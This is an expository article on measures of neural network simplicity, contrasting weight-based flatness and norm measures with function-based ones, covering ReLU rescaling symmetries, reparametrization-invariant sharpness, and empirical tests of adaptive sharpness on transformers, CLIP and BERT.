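# Parameter-Space and Function-Space Measures of Neural Network Simplicity

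## What the two kinds of measure measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, passes it through a series of layers and returns one or more numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear rule to each sum. A common rule is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples.

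When researchers call one trained network simpler than another, they may be referring to its weights or to the function it computes. The weights may be few or small, or the network may tolerate errors in them. The function may be smooth, have a short description, or turn up often when the weights are drawn at random. The two senses are not interchangeable, because many different weight settings produce exactly the same function.

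### From weights to functions

*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) formalizes the relation between a network's weights and the function it computes. The parameter-function map sends the complete list of weights, w, to the function that the network computes with them, f_w. Training changes w, but success on new data depends only on f_w. A parameter-space measure of simplicity is a number computed from w or from the behaviour of the training loss near w. A function-space measure depends only on the network's outputs, whatever weights produce them.

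The training loss L(w) measures how far the outputs of a network with weights w are from the correct answers, averaged over the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, lowers the loss in many small steps, each based on a small random sample of examples. Where SGD settles, the slope of the loss is near zero, so how the loss changes nearby depends mainly on its curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to every pair of weights, describes this curvature, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. A minimum is sharp if the Hessian has large eigenvalues, which means a small change in the weights can raise the loss a lot, and flat if the eigenvalues are small.

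Large networks commonly reach interpolation, the point in training at which they classify every training example correctly or fit it exactly. From then on, their performance on new data is what matters. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the generalization gap as the loss over the population of possible data minus the training loss, and estimate it as test loss minus training loss.

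### Why anyone measures simplicity

Classical learning theory suggests that a network with more weights than training examples will have a large gap between training and test performance, because it can memorize the examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues recall an experiment that confirmed this capacity to memorize, in which networks fitted randomly labelled images in not much more time than correctly labelled ones. Yet large networks generalize well on real data. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained 2,160 networks to 100% accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and a network with the maximum number of parameters performed best on the test images. If a preference for simplicity explains this, that simplicity can hardly be a low parameter count. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) make the same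 point more generally in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, writing that once a network has many more parameters than data points, its size may reveal little about which functions learning favours.

Measures of simplicity serve two purposes. One is to explain the generalization gap with a number that is low for networks that generalize well and high for networks that do not. The other is to support the claim that training tends to find simple functions among all those consistent with the data. This claim is about functions, so a number computed from the weights can support it only if there is further reason to think the number reflects how simple the function is.

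A measure can also be useful in training without explaining generalization. Weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weight norm to the training loss, often improves test performance. But as Cheng and colleagues point out, this does not imply that trained networks with smaller weights tend to have smaller generalization gaps.

### The main measures

Three parameter-space measures recur throughout the subject. The squared weight norm, Σ w_i², is the sum of the squared weights. The parameter count is the number of weights. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, λ_max, is the usual measure of sharpness, though there are closely related measures, such as the greatest rise in loss within a fixed distance ε of the minimum.

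On the function side, Novak and colleagues measure input sensitivity. They take the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of rates at which each class probability changes with each input value, and average its norm √(Σ J_ij²) over test inputs x. They use probabilities because the same quantity for the raw class scores predicted test performance less well. A simpler measure for functions of one real variable is the total change of slope, ∫ |f″(x)| dx. It equals 2 for |x|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1, and 0 for a straight line. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, relate this quantity to the representation cost, the smallest weight norm with which a network can compute a given function.

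Description length is the number of bits needed to specify a function. Its ideal form, Kolmogorov complexity K(f), is the length of the shortest program that produces f, and no algorithm can compute it in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues use computable stand-ins instead. One is Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression that is low for repetitive strings. Another is the size of the smallest logical expression for f. They found that the stand-ins correlate with one another but differ in which regularities they detect.

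The prior probability P(f) is the chance that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution compute f. In *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization*, Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) write it as an integral of the weight distribution over all w that the parameter-function map sends to f. For very small networks, one can estimate it by drawing weights and counting how often they compute f. Although the definition mentions weights, P(f) is a function-space measure because, once the architecture and the initialization are fixed, every w that computes f receives the same value.

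Three operations on the weights show how the measures differ. Layer rescaling multiplies the weights entering a ReLU layer by a positive number α and divides the weights leaving it by α. Unit permutation reorders the hidden units together with their connections. Neither changes any output. The third operation multiplies every weight by the same positive number c. In a ReLU network with D layers and no bias terms, this multiplies every output by c^D, which changes the scores but not which class scores highest. The table includes the path norm because layer rescaling leaves it unchanged. This norm is computed by multiplying the weights along each input-to-output path, squaring each product, summing over all paths and taking the square root, so the factors α and 1/α cancel within each product.

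| Measure | Layer rescaling | Unit permutation | All weights times c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weight norm | changes | same | multiplies by c² |
| Parameter count | same | same | same |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | changes | same | changes |
| Path norm | same | same | multiplies by c^D |
| Input sensitivity | same | same | changes |
| Total change of slope | same | same | multiplies by c^D |
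| Description length of the predicted labels | same | same | same |
| P(f), with f the predicted labels | same | same | same |

The table does not establish which measures depend only on the function. The parameter count passes in every column, but adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero raises it without changing the function. The path norm can also change while the function stays the same. If two hidden units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights are added, their contributions to the output cancel, but both increase the path norm. There is also no complete list of operations to check. According to *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026), characterizing all the symmetries of deeper networks is still an open problem.

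A weight measure can generally be turned into a measure of the function f by taking its minimum over every w that computes f. This minimum, of which representation cost is an example, depends only on f and the architecture. It can even come close to a description length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for one class of networks, the smallest weight norm (raised to a suitable power) that yields a string s grows in proportion to K(s)/log K(s). But this result applies only to the weights with the smallest norm, and training may find weights with a much larger one.

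### Three grades of "the same function"

The last column of the table depends on what counts as the same function, which papers define differently. The strictest definition requires two networks to give the same real-valued outputs on every possible input. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, call two weight settings that meet this definition "observationally equivalent". Layer rescaling and unit permutation both change the weights while preserving this equivalence.

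Under a looser standard, two networks are equivalent if they predict the same label for every input. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish soft predictions, the scores or probabilities for each class, from hard predictions, the class with the highest score. Multiplying all weights by c preserves the hard predictions but not the soft ones. Suppose a network gives two classes the scores 2 and 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73 for the first. If c^D is 10, the scores become 20 and 10 and the probability rises above 0.9999. The label stays the same, but the loss on that example and the curvature of the loss both change. Valle Pérez and colleagues use hard predictions when they study a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function is a string of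 128 labels, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings, roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Nobody can list all possible photographs, so in practice two networks count as the same function if they give the same labels on a finite sample. In their image experiments, Zhang and colleagues identify a function with its labels on the training set plus a test set. P(f) is then the probability of that string of labels, and it includes all networks that agree on those images, however they behave on others. This is a weak standard of sameness. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement on a given set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy, and that the networks could differ on unfamiliar ones.

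A result about "functionally equivalent" networks may be much stronger or much weaker than it sounds. A measure based on the labels networks assign to a sample cannot detect differences in confidence or differences on inputs outside the sample. Input sensitivity can detect differences in confidence even when the networks agree on every label.

### Two forms of disagreement

The two kinds of measure can disagree in two ways. First, a parameter-space measure can assign many values to the same function. For example, rescaling a network's layers can change its squared weight norm without changing the function it computes. This problem is conceptual, because the norm is not a property of the function and so gives no definite answer to how simple the function is. Second, when two networks compute different functions, a parameter-space measure can rank one as simpler while a function-space measure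 ranks the other as simpler.

Because many weight settings can compute the same function, a reversal is easy to construct. Given a flatter network A and a sharper network B, one can rescale A's layers until A is the sharper of the two, without changing either network's outputs. Dinh and colleagues conclude that the geometry of weight space can alter the ranking between functions. The construction shows that a reversal is possible, but it doesn't imply that training produces networks with such lopsided layers. A reversal can also arise without rescaling, as when a larger network computes a smoother function.

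Cheng and colleagues provide evidence on how much this matters in practice. They trained populations of networks, looked for pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and lower complexity than the other, and counted a contradiction whenever that network had the larger generalization gap. Their complexity measures included the weight norm and a function norm, which is the overall size of the network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting each input's average score. They measured sharpness in several ways, and fairly large disturbances of the weights generally gave the best results. In a population of wide residual networks (a standard image architecture) trained by SGD, contradictions occurred in 2.1% of pairs with the weight norm and 1.7% with the function norm. When they pooled networks of four architectures, the figures were 29.9% with the weight norm and 2.1%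 with the function norm.

They suggest that the weight norm performs well in the single population because SGD with weight decay may keep the layers in balance, which would limit how much rescaling can distort comparisons. That seems plausible, but it cannot be the full explanation, because the path norm is immune to layer rescaling and still led to contradictions in 36.8% of pairs in the pooled comparison. The function norm was also unreliable for wide residual networks without normalization layers, where it failed about 31% of the time and no other measure in the study gave strong results.

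### Flat minima and short messages

An early argument for treating flatness as simplicity was based on message length. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes a sender who sees the inputs and correct outputs of the training examples and a receiver who sees only the inputs. The sender fits a network and transmits its weights, then its errors, so that the receiver can reconstruct every correct output. By the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

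If the sender and receiver agree beforehand to code the weights using a bell curve of fixed width σ, the length of the message needed to send them is, up to a constant, Σ w_i²/(2σ²). Weight decay therefore shortens the message, but crudely, because every weight is sent to the same fine precision even though many could be much less precise without harm. Hinton and van Camp instead let the sender transmit each weight as a distribution Q, and show that the message length for that weight is ∫ Q(w) log(Q(w)/P(w)) dw, where P is the distribution agreed in advance. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much Q differs from P. Widening Q towards the width of P shortens the message for the weight, but it also adds noise to the outputs and so lengthens the description of the errors. The net reduction in length is greatest for weights whose exact values have little effect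 on the outputs.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, turned this into a search procedure. They place a box around a weight setting, within which the network's outputs hardly change. The box's half-width Δw_i along each axis is the precision required for that weight. Specifying the weights then takes −Σ log₂ Δw_i bits, apart from a constant. A flat minimum is simple in the sense that its weights take fewer bits to specify. For example, doubling every half-width in a network of a thousand weights saves a thousand bits.

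Even then, flat minima could have large weights. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where the lowest possible error is 9.27%, ten networks from the flat-minimum search came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit, while ten networks trained in the ordinary way missed it by 1.10 to 1.37 points. The flat solutions relied on a single hidden unit with a weight of 30 or −30, which the squared norm penalizes heavily. The two parameter-space measures therefore favored different solutions, although each has a justification as a code length.

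The argument also works in only one direction. The weights of a known architecture determine the function, so a short message for the weights guarantees a short description of the function. A long message does not show that the function is complex, since a simple function can have weights that take more bits than necessary to describe. Flatness is also only part of the message. Dinh and colleagues attribute the problem with flatness to the fact that it depends on how one parameterizes the network, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not. If one records a weight in units a tenth the size, P and Q both become ten times as wide, and the number of bits stays the same. Flatness changes because it depends on the width of Q but not on P.

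## Rescaling a ReLU network without changing its outputs

Recording every weight in smaller units changes the sharpness of all minima by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the ranking, because one can choose the factor α separately for each network. Dinh and colleagues base most of their argument against flatness on this operation.

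### How the transformation works

Rescaling depends on a property of the ReLU called non-negative homogeneity, which means that ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every α > 0. Both sides equal αz if z is positive and zero otherwise. A network with one hidden layer and no biases computes f(x) = θ2·ReLU(θ1x), where θ1 and θ2 are the weights of the two layers. The transformation T_α replaces (θ1, θ2) with (αθ1, θ2/α). This multiplies the hidden units' outputs by α and divides the second layer's weights by α, so the network's output is unchanged for every x.

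If the hidden units have biases, one multiplies these by α too and leaves the output bias unchanged. In a network with K layers, each layer can have its own factor, and the function stays the same as long as the factors multiply to 1. Each hidden unit can also have its own factor. Zhang and colleagues point out that such unit-by-unit rescaling can change flatness measures as well, so correcting for the scale of whole layers would not be enough.

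The loss depends on the weights only through the function the network computes, so L(αθ1, θ2/α) = L(θ1, θ2) for all weights. Differentiating both sides shows that rescaling multiplies the first-layer gradient by 1/α and the second-layer gradient by α. Differentiating again gives the new Hessian as DHD, where H is the old Hessian and D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for each first-layer weight and α for each second-layer weight. Curvature among first-layer weights is therefore multiplied by 1/α², curvature among second-layer weights is multiplied by α², and the mixed terms stay the same. For example, if the first-layer weights shrink to a tenth of their size, a step of fixed size is ten times as large relative to them, so the loss curves a hundred times as much in those directions.

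Dinh and colleagues also show that, at points that are not minima, the gradient can grow without limit as α shrinks, while the function stays fixed. The loss therefore has no maximum slope over weight space, although some proofs about generalization assume one.

### An example with two weights

The smallest case has one weight in each layer, both positive, and a single training example with input 1 and correct output 1. The network outputs θ1θ2 on this example, and the loss is ½(θ1θ2 − 1)². Its minima form the hyperbola θ1θ2 = 1, and the network computes the same function, ReLU(x), at every point on it.

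At any of these minima, the Hessian has θ2² and θ1² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 0 and θ1² + θ2², and the larger one equals the squared weight norm. At (1, 1), both the larger eigenvalue and the squared norm are 2. Applying T_α with α = 10 moves the network to (10, 0.1), where both are 100.01. The network is then about fifty times less simple by either measure, although it still computes ReLU(x).

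The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the hyperbola. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) calls this kind of flatness, which comes only from redundancy in the weights, "false flatness". It uses "intrinsic flatness" only for low curvature that remains after the redundant directions are removed.

The sharpness equals the squared norm in a two-layer network, but not generally in deeper ones. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, derive the largest eigenvalue for a chain of any number of single weights w_j with product τ. With the loss and input used here, their formula becomes τ² Σ 1/w_j². They study linear networks, but the formula also applies here because the ReLU has no effect while the weights and input are positive. For the three weights 4, ½ and ½, the squared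 norm is 16.5 and the sharpness is about 8.06. At every depth, the flattest minimum is the balanced one, where all weights have the same magnitude.

### Three definitions of flatness

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of a flat minimum, and Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, still finds none in common use. Dinh and colleagues test three definitions.

One definition, based on Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description of flat minima, measures flatness by the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays within a fixed tolerance. By this definition every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is infinitely flat, provided neither layer is entirely zero, so the measure cannot rank these minima. In the two-weight example with a tolerance of 0.005, the region is the strip where θ1θ2 lies between 0.9 and 1.1. At a given θ1 the strip has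 width 0.2/θ1, so its area between θ1 = 1 and θ1 = R is 0.2 ln R, which grows without limit as R does. The general proof starts from a small box around the minimum inside which the loss hardly changes. T_α maps the box to another region with equally low loss and multiplies its volume by α^(n1−n2), where n1 and n2 are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If n1 and n2 differ, a suitable α makes the volume arbitrarily large. If they are equal, repeated rescaling produces infinitely many non-overlapping boxes of the same volume within one connected region, so the region's volume is again infinite.

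Measures based on the Hessian fail differently, because rescaling can make them arbitrarily large without changing the function. At a minimum, the Hessian's spectral norm is its largest eigenvalue. If the Hessian is nonzero, it has a nonzero diagonal entry, which rescaling can multiply by any factor, so the spectral norm can grow without bound. The trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, so it can too. In a network with more layers, rescaling can make many directions sharp at once, so it isn't enough to require that most directions be flat. One can shrink every layer except the one with the fewest weights and enlarge that one to compensate. If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has n weights, this can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any chosen bound.

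The remaining definition, ε-sharpness, is the greatest rise in loss within distance ε of the minimum, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum. Dinh and colleagues choose α so that the first layer has norm exactly ε. A perturbation of size ε can then set that layer to zero and reduce the network to a constant output. In the example with ε = 0.1, the sharpness at (1, 1) is about 0.011. At (0.1, 10) it is at least 0.5, because the perturbation can reduce the output to 0. Their general proof shows only that the loss can reach at least that of the best constant function, but with squared error it can rise further. At (0.01, 100), raising the first weight by 0.1 gives an output of 11 and a loss of 50. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar construction for a variant of ε-sharpness restricted to perturbations within a randomly chosen subspace.

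### Which of these minima training can reach

Gradient descent may not stop at a point like (10, 0.1), because with step size η it cannot settle stably at a minimum whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. A step size of 0.1 therefore rules out every minimum in the example with θ1² + θ2² above 20. Mulayoff and Michaeli show gradient descent starting near a sharp minimum of a two-weight network and moving along the valley until it reaches a flat enough point. So the extreme cases in Dinh and colleagues' proofs are probably rare among networks trained with ordinary step sizes.

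This does little to make flatness a better measure of the function, though. In the linear networks that Mulayoff and Michaeli analyze, all global minima compute the same function when the training inputs are sufficiently varied. The step size affects which implementation of that function training finds, and differences in sharpness between these minima have no bearing on generalization.

They also criticize the common practice of comparing two minima by plotting the loss along the straight line between them. The loss at a fraction t of the way from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) is ½(8.1)²t²(1 − t)². This curve is symmetric, so the two minima look equally sharp, although one is fifty times sharper than the other in the full weight space.

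### A steeper function with smaller weights

In the two-weight network, the norm can also reverse the ranking of two different functions, so that the steeper one counts as simpler. A balanced network with slope 3 has θ1 = θ2 = √3 and a squared norm of 6, while the unbalanced network (10, 0.1) has slope 1 and a squared norm of 100.01. Sharpness gives the same reversed ranking if each network is at the minimum for its own training example, with correct outputs 3 and 1 respectively.

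These networks fit different data, but adding a second hidden unit that responds only to negative inputs allows a comparison on the same data. Network A computes x for positive inputs and −3x for negative ones, with weights (1, 1) in the first unit and weights of magnitude (√3, √3) in the second. Network B computes |x|, with weights (10, 0.1) in the first unit and weights of magnitude (1, 1) in the second. Both fit the training example at x = 1 exactly. A has a squared norm of 8 and a sharpness of 2, while B has a squared norm of 102.01 and a sharpness of 100.01. Both weight-based measures are therefore lower for A, even though its total change of slope is 4, compared with 2 for B.

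Balancing the layers before measuring would fix this particular comparison. In *Minimum sharpness*, Ibayashi, Hamaguchi and Imaizumi (2021) take the smallest Hessian trace over all layer rescalings. This gives 6 for the single-unit network with slope 3 and 2 for the one with slope 1.

### Arbitrary changes of coordinates

Dinh and colleagues' more general objection does not depend on the ReLU. One can describe the same networks by their weights θ or by new coordinates η, where θ = g(η). The functions, and how well they generalize, are the same in either description. At a minimum of the loss, though, the Hessian changes from H in the original coordinates to JᵀHJ in the new ones, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. If g stretches the space around one minimum and compresses it around another, the sharper minimum can become the flatter one. Dinh and colleagues construct transformations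 that act only inside a small ball, so one can adjust the sharpness of each minimum in any finite set separately. They conclude that a correlation between flatness and generalization means nothing until one has specified the parametrization.

Weight normalization, which is used in practice, is a change of this kind. It writes each weight vector as w = s·v/‖v‖, where s is a scale and v is a vector whose length has no effect on w. But a perturbation of size 0.1 can turn a v of length 1 by almost six degrees, and a v of length 100 by less than a tenth of a degree. Every minimum therefore has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp or flat with respect to v. Here, lengthening v can make even the random-subspace version of ε-sharpness arbitrarily low.

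In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) measured how reparametrization changes the Laplace approximation to the log marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models that includes the determinant of the Hessian. For one trained network, the score was −212.7 in the ordinary weights and −227.1 after they rewrote the network with weight normalization. The loss term was −143.4 both times.

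A possible answer is to compare flatness only within one parametrization. *On the curvature of the loss landscape* (2023) objects that Dinh and colleagues compared two descriptions of a model in one shared space, when each measure belongs to its own parameter space. This is a fair restriction on coordinate changes, but it does not rule out layer rescaling, since (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are points in the same parameter space.

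### Transforming the metric along with the coordinates

Kristiadi and colleagues offer a more constructive reply. They argue that the trouble arises because people change the coordinates but forget to transform the metric, a positive-definite matrix G that gives a small step δ the squared length δᵀGδ. The metric is usually the identity matrix, which drops out of the formulas, so the need to transform it is easy to miss.

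They keep the metric G explicit and compute sharpness from E = G⁻¹H. Let the new coordinates be ψ = φ(θ), where J is now the matrix of derivatives of φ. At a minimum, H becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹. G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹, so E becomes JEJ⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, trace and determinant as E. Their worked example uses the loss Σθ_i² and the change ψ = 3θ. Each diagonal entry of the Hessian falls from 2 to 2/9 and each diagonal entry of the metric from 1 to 1/9, so their ratio remains 2.

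This answers the objection from one-to-one changes of coordinates, but not the objection from layer rescaling, which moves the network to a different point in the same coordinates. With the identity as the metric in θ, the networks (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have sharpness 2 and 100.01 in every coordinate system. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave such symmetries to future work. Dangel, one of the co-authors, later returned to them in *Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025), which concerns transformers. The argument also doesn't directly cover weight normalization when the length of v is free, because many values of v then describe the same w.

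It also leaves open which metric to use. Any positive-definite matrix preserves invariance, and the choice determines the ranking. The table shows the largest eigenvalue of G⁻¹H under three metrics, with every network at the minimum for its own training example. The first is the identity. The second measures relative changes, so doubling a weight counts the same whether the weight is large or small. In the example, its matrix has 1/θ1² and 1/θ2² on the diagonal. The third is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights alters the probabilities the network assigns to outputs.

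| Weights | Slope | Identity | Relative change | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 2 | 1 |
| (√3, √3) | 3 | 6 | 18 | 1 |

The relative metric gives both networks of slope 1 the same value and ranks the steeper one as sharper. The identity does neither.

The Fisher column needs a qualification because the Fisher matrix has no inverse in a network with redundant weights. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher matrix, so it requires that inverse. Kristiadi and colleagues note that a Fisher matrix without an inverse is not a valid metric. In the example, if one treats squared error as the log-probability of a bell curve of width 1, the Fisher matrix at a minimum equals the Hessian. Restricting both to the one direction in which they are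 not zero gives a ratio of 1 for every network, so the measure is invariant but cannot distinguish between networks. In practice, people make the matrix invertible by adding a small positive number to its diagonal, and the result then depends on that number.

Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the optimizer usually implies the metric. Plain gradient descent corresponds to the identity matrix, and Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size for each weight, corresponds to a matrix built from past squared gradients. Under these metrics, Adam's minima were much sharper than those of SGD. This convention is sensible for studying optimization but awkward as a measure of the function, because two training runs could end at identical weights and still receive different sharpness values.

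*Flatness After All?* (2025) measures the length of a step by how much it changes the loss on individual examples. Rangamani, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima*, treat all rescaled versions of a network as a single point, which removes the redundancy before they measure flatness. The new space still needs a metric, and Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, simply fixes one at the outset.

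### Gradients with respect to the input

If flatness in weight space depends so much on how the network is parameterized, a natural alternative is to measure how fast the function's output changes with its input. Dinh and colleagues consider this measure but caution that input gradients depend on the coordinates of the input. If u is a preprocessed version of x, with x = ξ(u), the gradient with respect to u is the gradient with respect to x multiplied by the derivatives of ξ.

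Even standardization, which divides each input feature by its spread, can reverse a ranking of networks by steepness. Suppose one network computes 3x1, another computes 2x2, and x2 varies ten times as widely as x1. In raw units, the first network is steeper, with a slope of 3 compared with 2. If x2 is measured in units ten times as large, the second network's slope becomes 20 while the first's remains 3. Euclidean distance between images raises a similar problem, because shifting an image by one to four pixels can produce a large distance even though a person would hardly notice the change.

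The dependence is less of a problem for input gradients than for weights. Networks compared on the same preprocessed inputs all have the same u, so two weight settings that compute the same function have the same input gradients.

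## Rescaling-invariant sharpness tested on transformers

Several researchers have tried to redefine sharpness so that, like input gradients, it is the same for all networks that compute the same function. A measure can be mathematically proven to have this property and still fail to predict which networks do well on new data, so its predictions have to be tested by experiment.

### How the repairs work

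One approach is to take the lowest sharpness among all equivalent networks. Ibayashi and colleagues' minimum sharpness does this for layer rescaling. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) applies the idea to the last layer of a classifier. Class probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves them unchanged. The corrected measure is the minimum of the original one over all such additions. Such a minimum is invariant by construction, but only to the transformations it covers.

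Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines curvature with weight size. In the network θ2·ReLU(θ1x) with positive weights and input 1, the curvature along θ1 is θ2². Multiplying it by θ1² gives (θ1θ2)², which depends only on the function's slope. Da Silva and colleagues describe relative flatness as invariant to rescaling layers and individual units. Its derivation splits the generalization gap into two terms. The first depends on how well the training examples represent the data, and the second depends on how robust the loss is to changes in the network's internal features. Relative flatness addresses the second.

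Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in *ASAM* (2021), is the greatest rise in loss, L(w + δ) − L(w), over all perturbations δ for which the vector of ratios δ_i/|w_i| has length at most ρ. The limit on how far each weight can move is proportional to its size, so a weight of 10 can move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. Kwon and colleagues also use this measure in training. At each step, their method moves the weights to roughly the point of highest loss in the allowed region, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights.

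In the two-weight network, write the perturbed weights as θ1(1 + u1) and θ2(1 + u2). The output for input 1 becomes θ1θ2(1 + u1)(1 + u2), so the loss depends on the original weights only through their product. With correct output 1 and ρ = 0.1, the worst perturbation raises both weights by about 7.1%, and the loss rises by 0.0107. The rise is the same at every point on the hyperbola θ1θ2 = 1, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). In any network, perturbing the weights this way makes the worst-case rise in loss invariant to transformations that multiply each weight by a positive number and preserve the function.

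Fisher sharpness instead uses the Fisher information matrix as its metric, which in principle covers every smooth function-preserving transformation.

### Removing the scale of the class scores

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the size of the class scores, also called logits. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, it falls towards zero if the scores keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly. To correct for this, Tsuzuku and colleagues proposed logit normalization in 2020. For each input x, it divides the scores by their standard deviation across the K classes:

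f̃_k(x) = f_k(x) / √((1/K) Σ_j (f_j(x) − f̄(x))²),

where f̄(x) is the average score. Scores of 2 and 1 become 4 and 2, and so do scores of 20 and 10. The result no longer depends on the scale of the last layer, but because each input has its own divisor, normalization also removes some differences in confidence between inputs. With two classes it removes all of them, since the normalized scores are always exactly 2 apart unless they were tied.

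### Large image and text models

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested adaptive sharpness on transformers. They looked for evidence of a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates closely with generalization, or a weak one, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp ones do too.

They used the Kendall rank correlation τ, which is the share of network pairs that sharpness and test error rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A positive τ supports the idea that flatter networks generalize better. They compared only networks with the same architecture and evaluated sharpness on the same training points. Their main measure was the greatest rise in loss on batches of 256 training examples when each weight could change by at most a fraction ρ of its size,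 such as 0.2%. They also measured the average rise under random perturbations.

One group contained 56 ViT-B/16 vision transformers, which divide an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They were trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with different amounts of weight decay, image augmentation and random omission of units or layers. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Another group was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k collection. The study also included 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and 71 of these were trained further on ImageNet. The text models were 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

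The table gives the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error on the task each group trained for. Each range covers three values of ρ.

| Models | Worst case, normalized scores | Worst case, raw scores | Average case, normalized scores | Average case, raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet from scratch | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
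| CLIP | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| BERT | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |

Most of the correlations are near zero or negative. A τ of −0.42 means that, ignoring ties, the flatter network had the higher test error in 71% of pairs. The clear exception is average-case sharpness with normalized scores, measured on the networks trained from scratch. In that group, it also had correlations of 0.29 to 0.44 on five other image test sets. But the same measure had negative correlations for the ImageNet-21k group and CLIP. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness mostly separated networks trained with random omission from the rest, without ranking them by test error. When they combined the two ImageNet groups, the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalized much better but had higher worst-case sharpness, which is also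 evidence against the weak hypothesis.

The near-zero correlations for BERT on MNLI are less informative than they look because the 50 models differed only in their random seeds and had almost the same accuracy, which left little for sharpness to predict. Their accuracy varied far more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts such as relying on shared words. On one part of HANS, error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%, and all twelve versions of adaptive sharpness correlated negatively with them, from −0.09 to −0.58.

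For CLIP, the correlations between worst-case sharpness and test error were also negative on all the unfamiliar data (artistic renditions, sketches, photographs chosen to be difficult, and objects in unusual settings), ranging from −0.06 to −0.58. Some average-case measures correlated positively with test error at the largest ρ, but the strongest correlation for any version of sharpness was −0.67.

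### A smaller test and the role of the learning rate

Many of these large models had not reached zero training error, but adaptive sharpness measures curvature only near a minimum. Elsewhere, at small ρ, the worst-case version mainly reflects the slope of the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks (a standard convolutional architecture for images) and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error.

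For the ResNets, adaptive worst-case sharpness had a τ of 0.30 with normalized scores and −0.36 with raw scores at the smaller radii highlighted in the paper. For the transformers, τ was −0.20 and −0.68, respectively. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation settings, the correlation was strongly positive, but it did not hold across settings.

In the same experiment, making sharpness invariant to rescaling did not improve its predictions. With raw scores, ordinary worst-case sharpness, which puts the same limit on the change to every weight, had correlations of 0.29 to 0.30 for the ResNets at all four radii tested. The correlations for the adaptive version ranged from −0.36 to 0.26, and their sign depended on the radius. The networks were all trained in the usual way and nobody had rescaled them to make them look sharp, so the distortion that adaptive sharpness removes may have been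 small.

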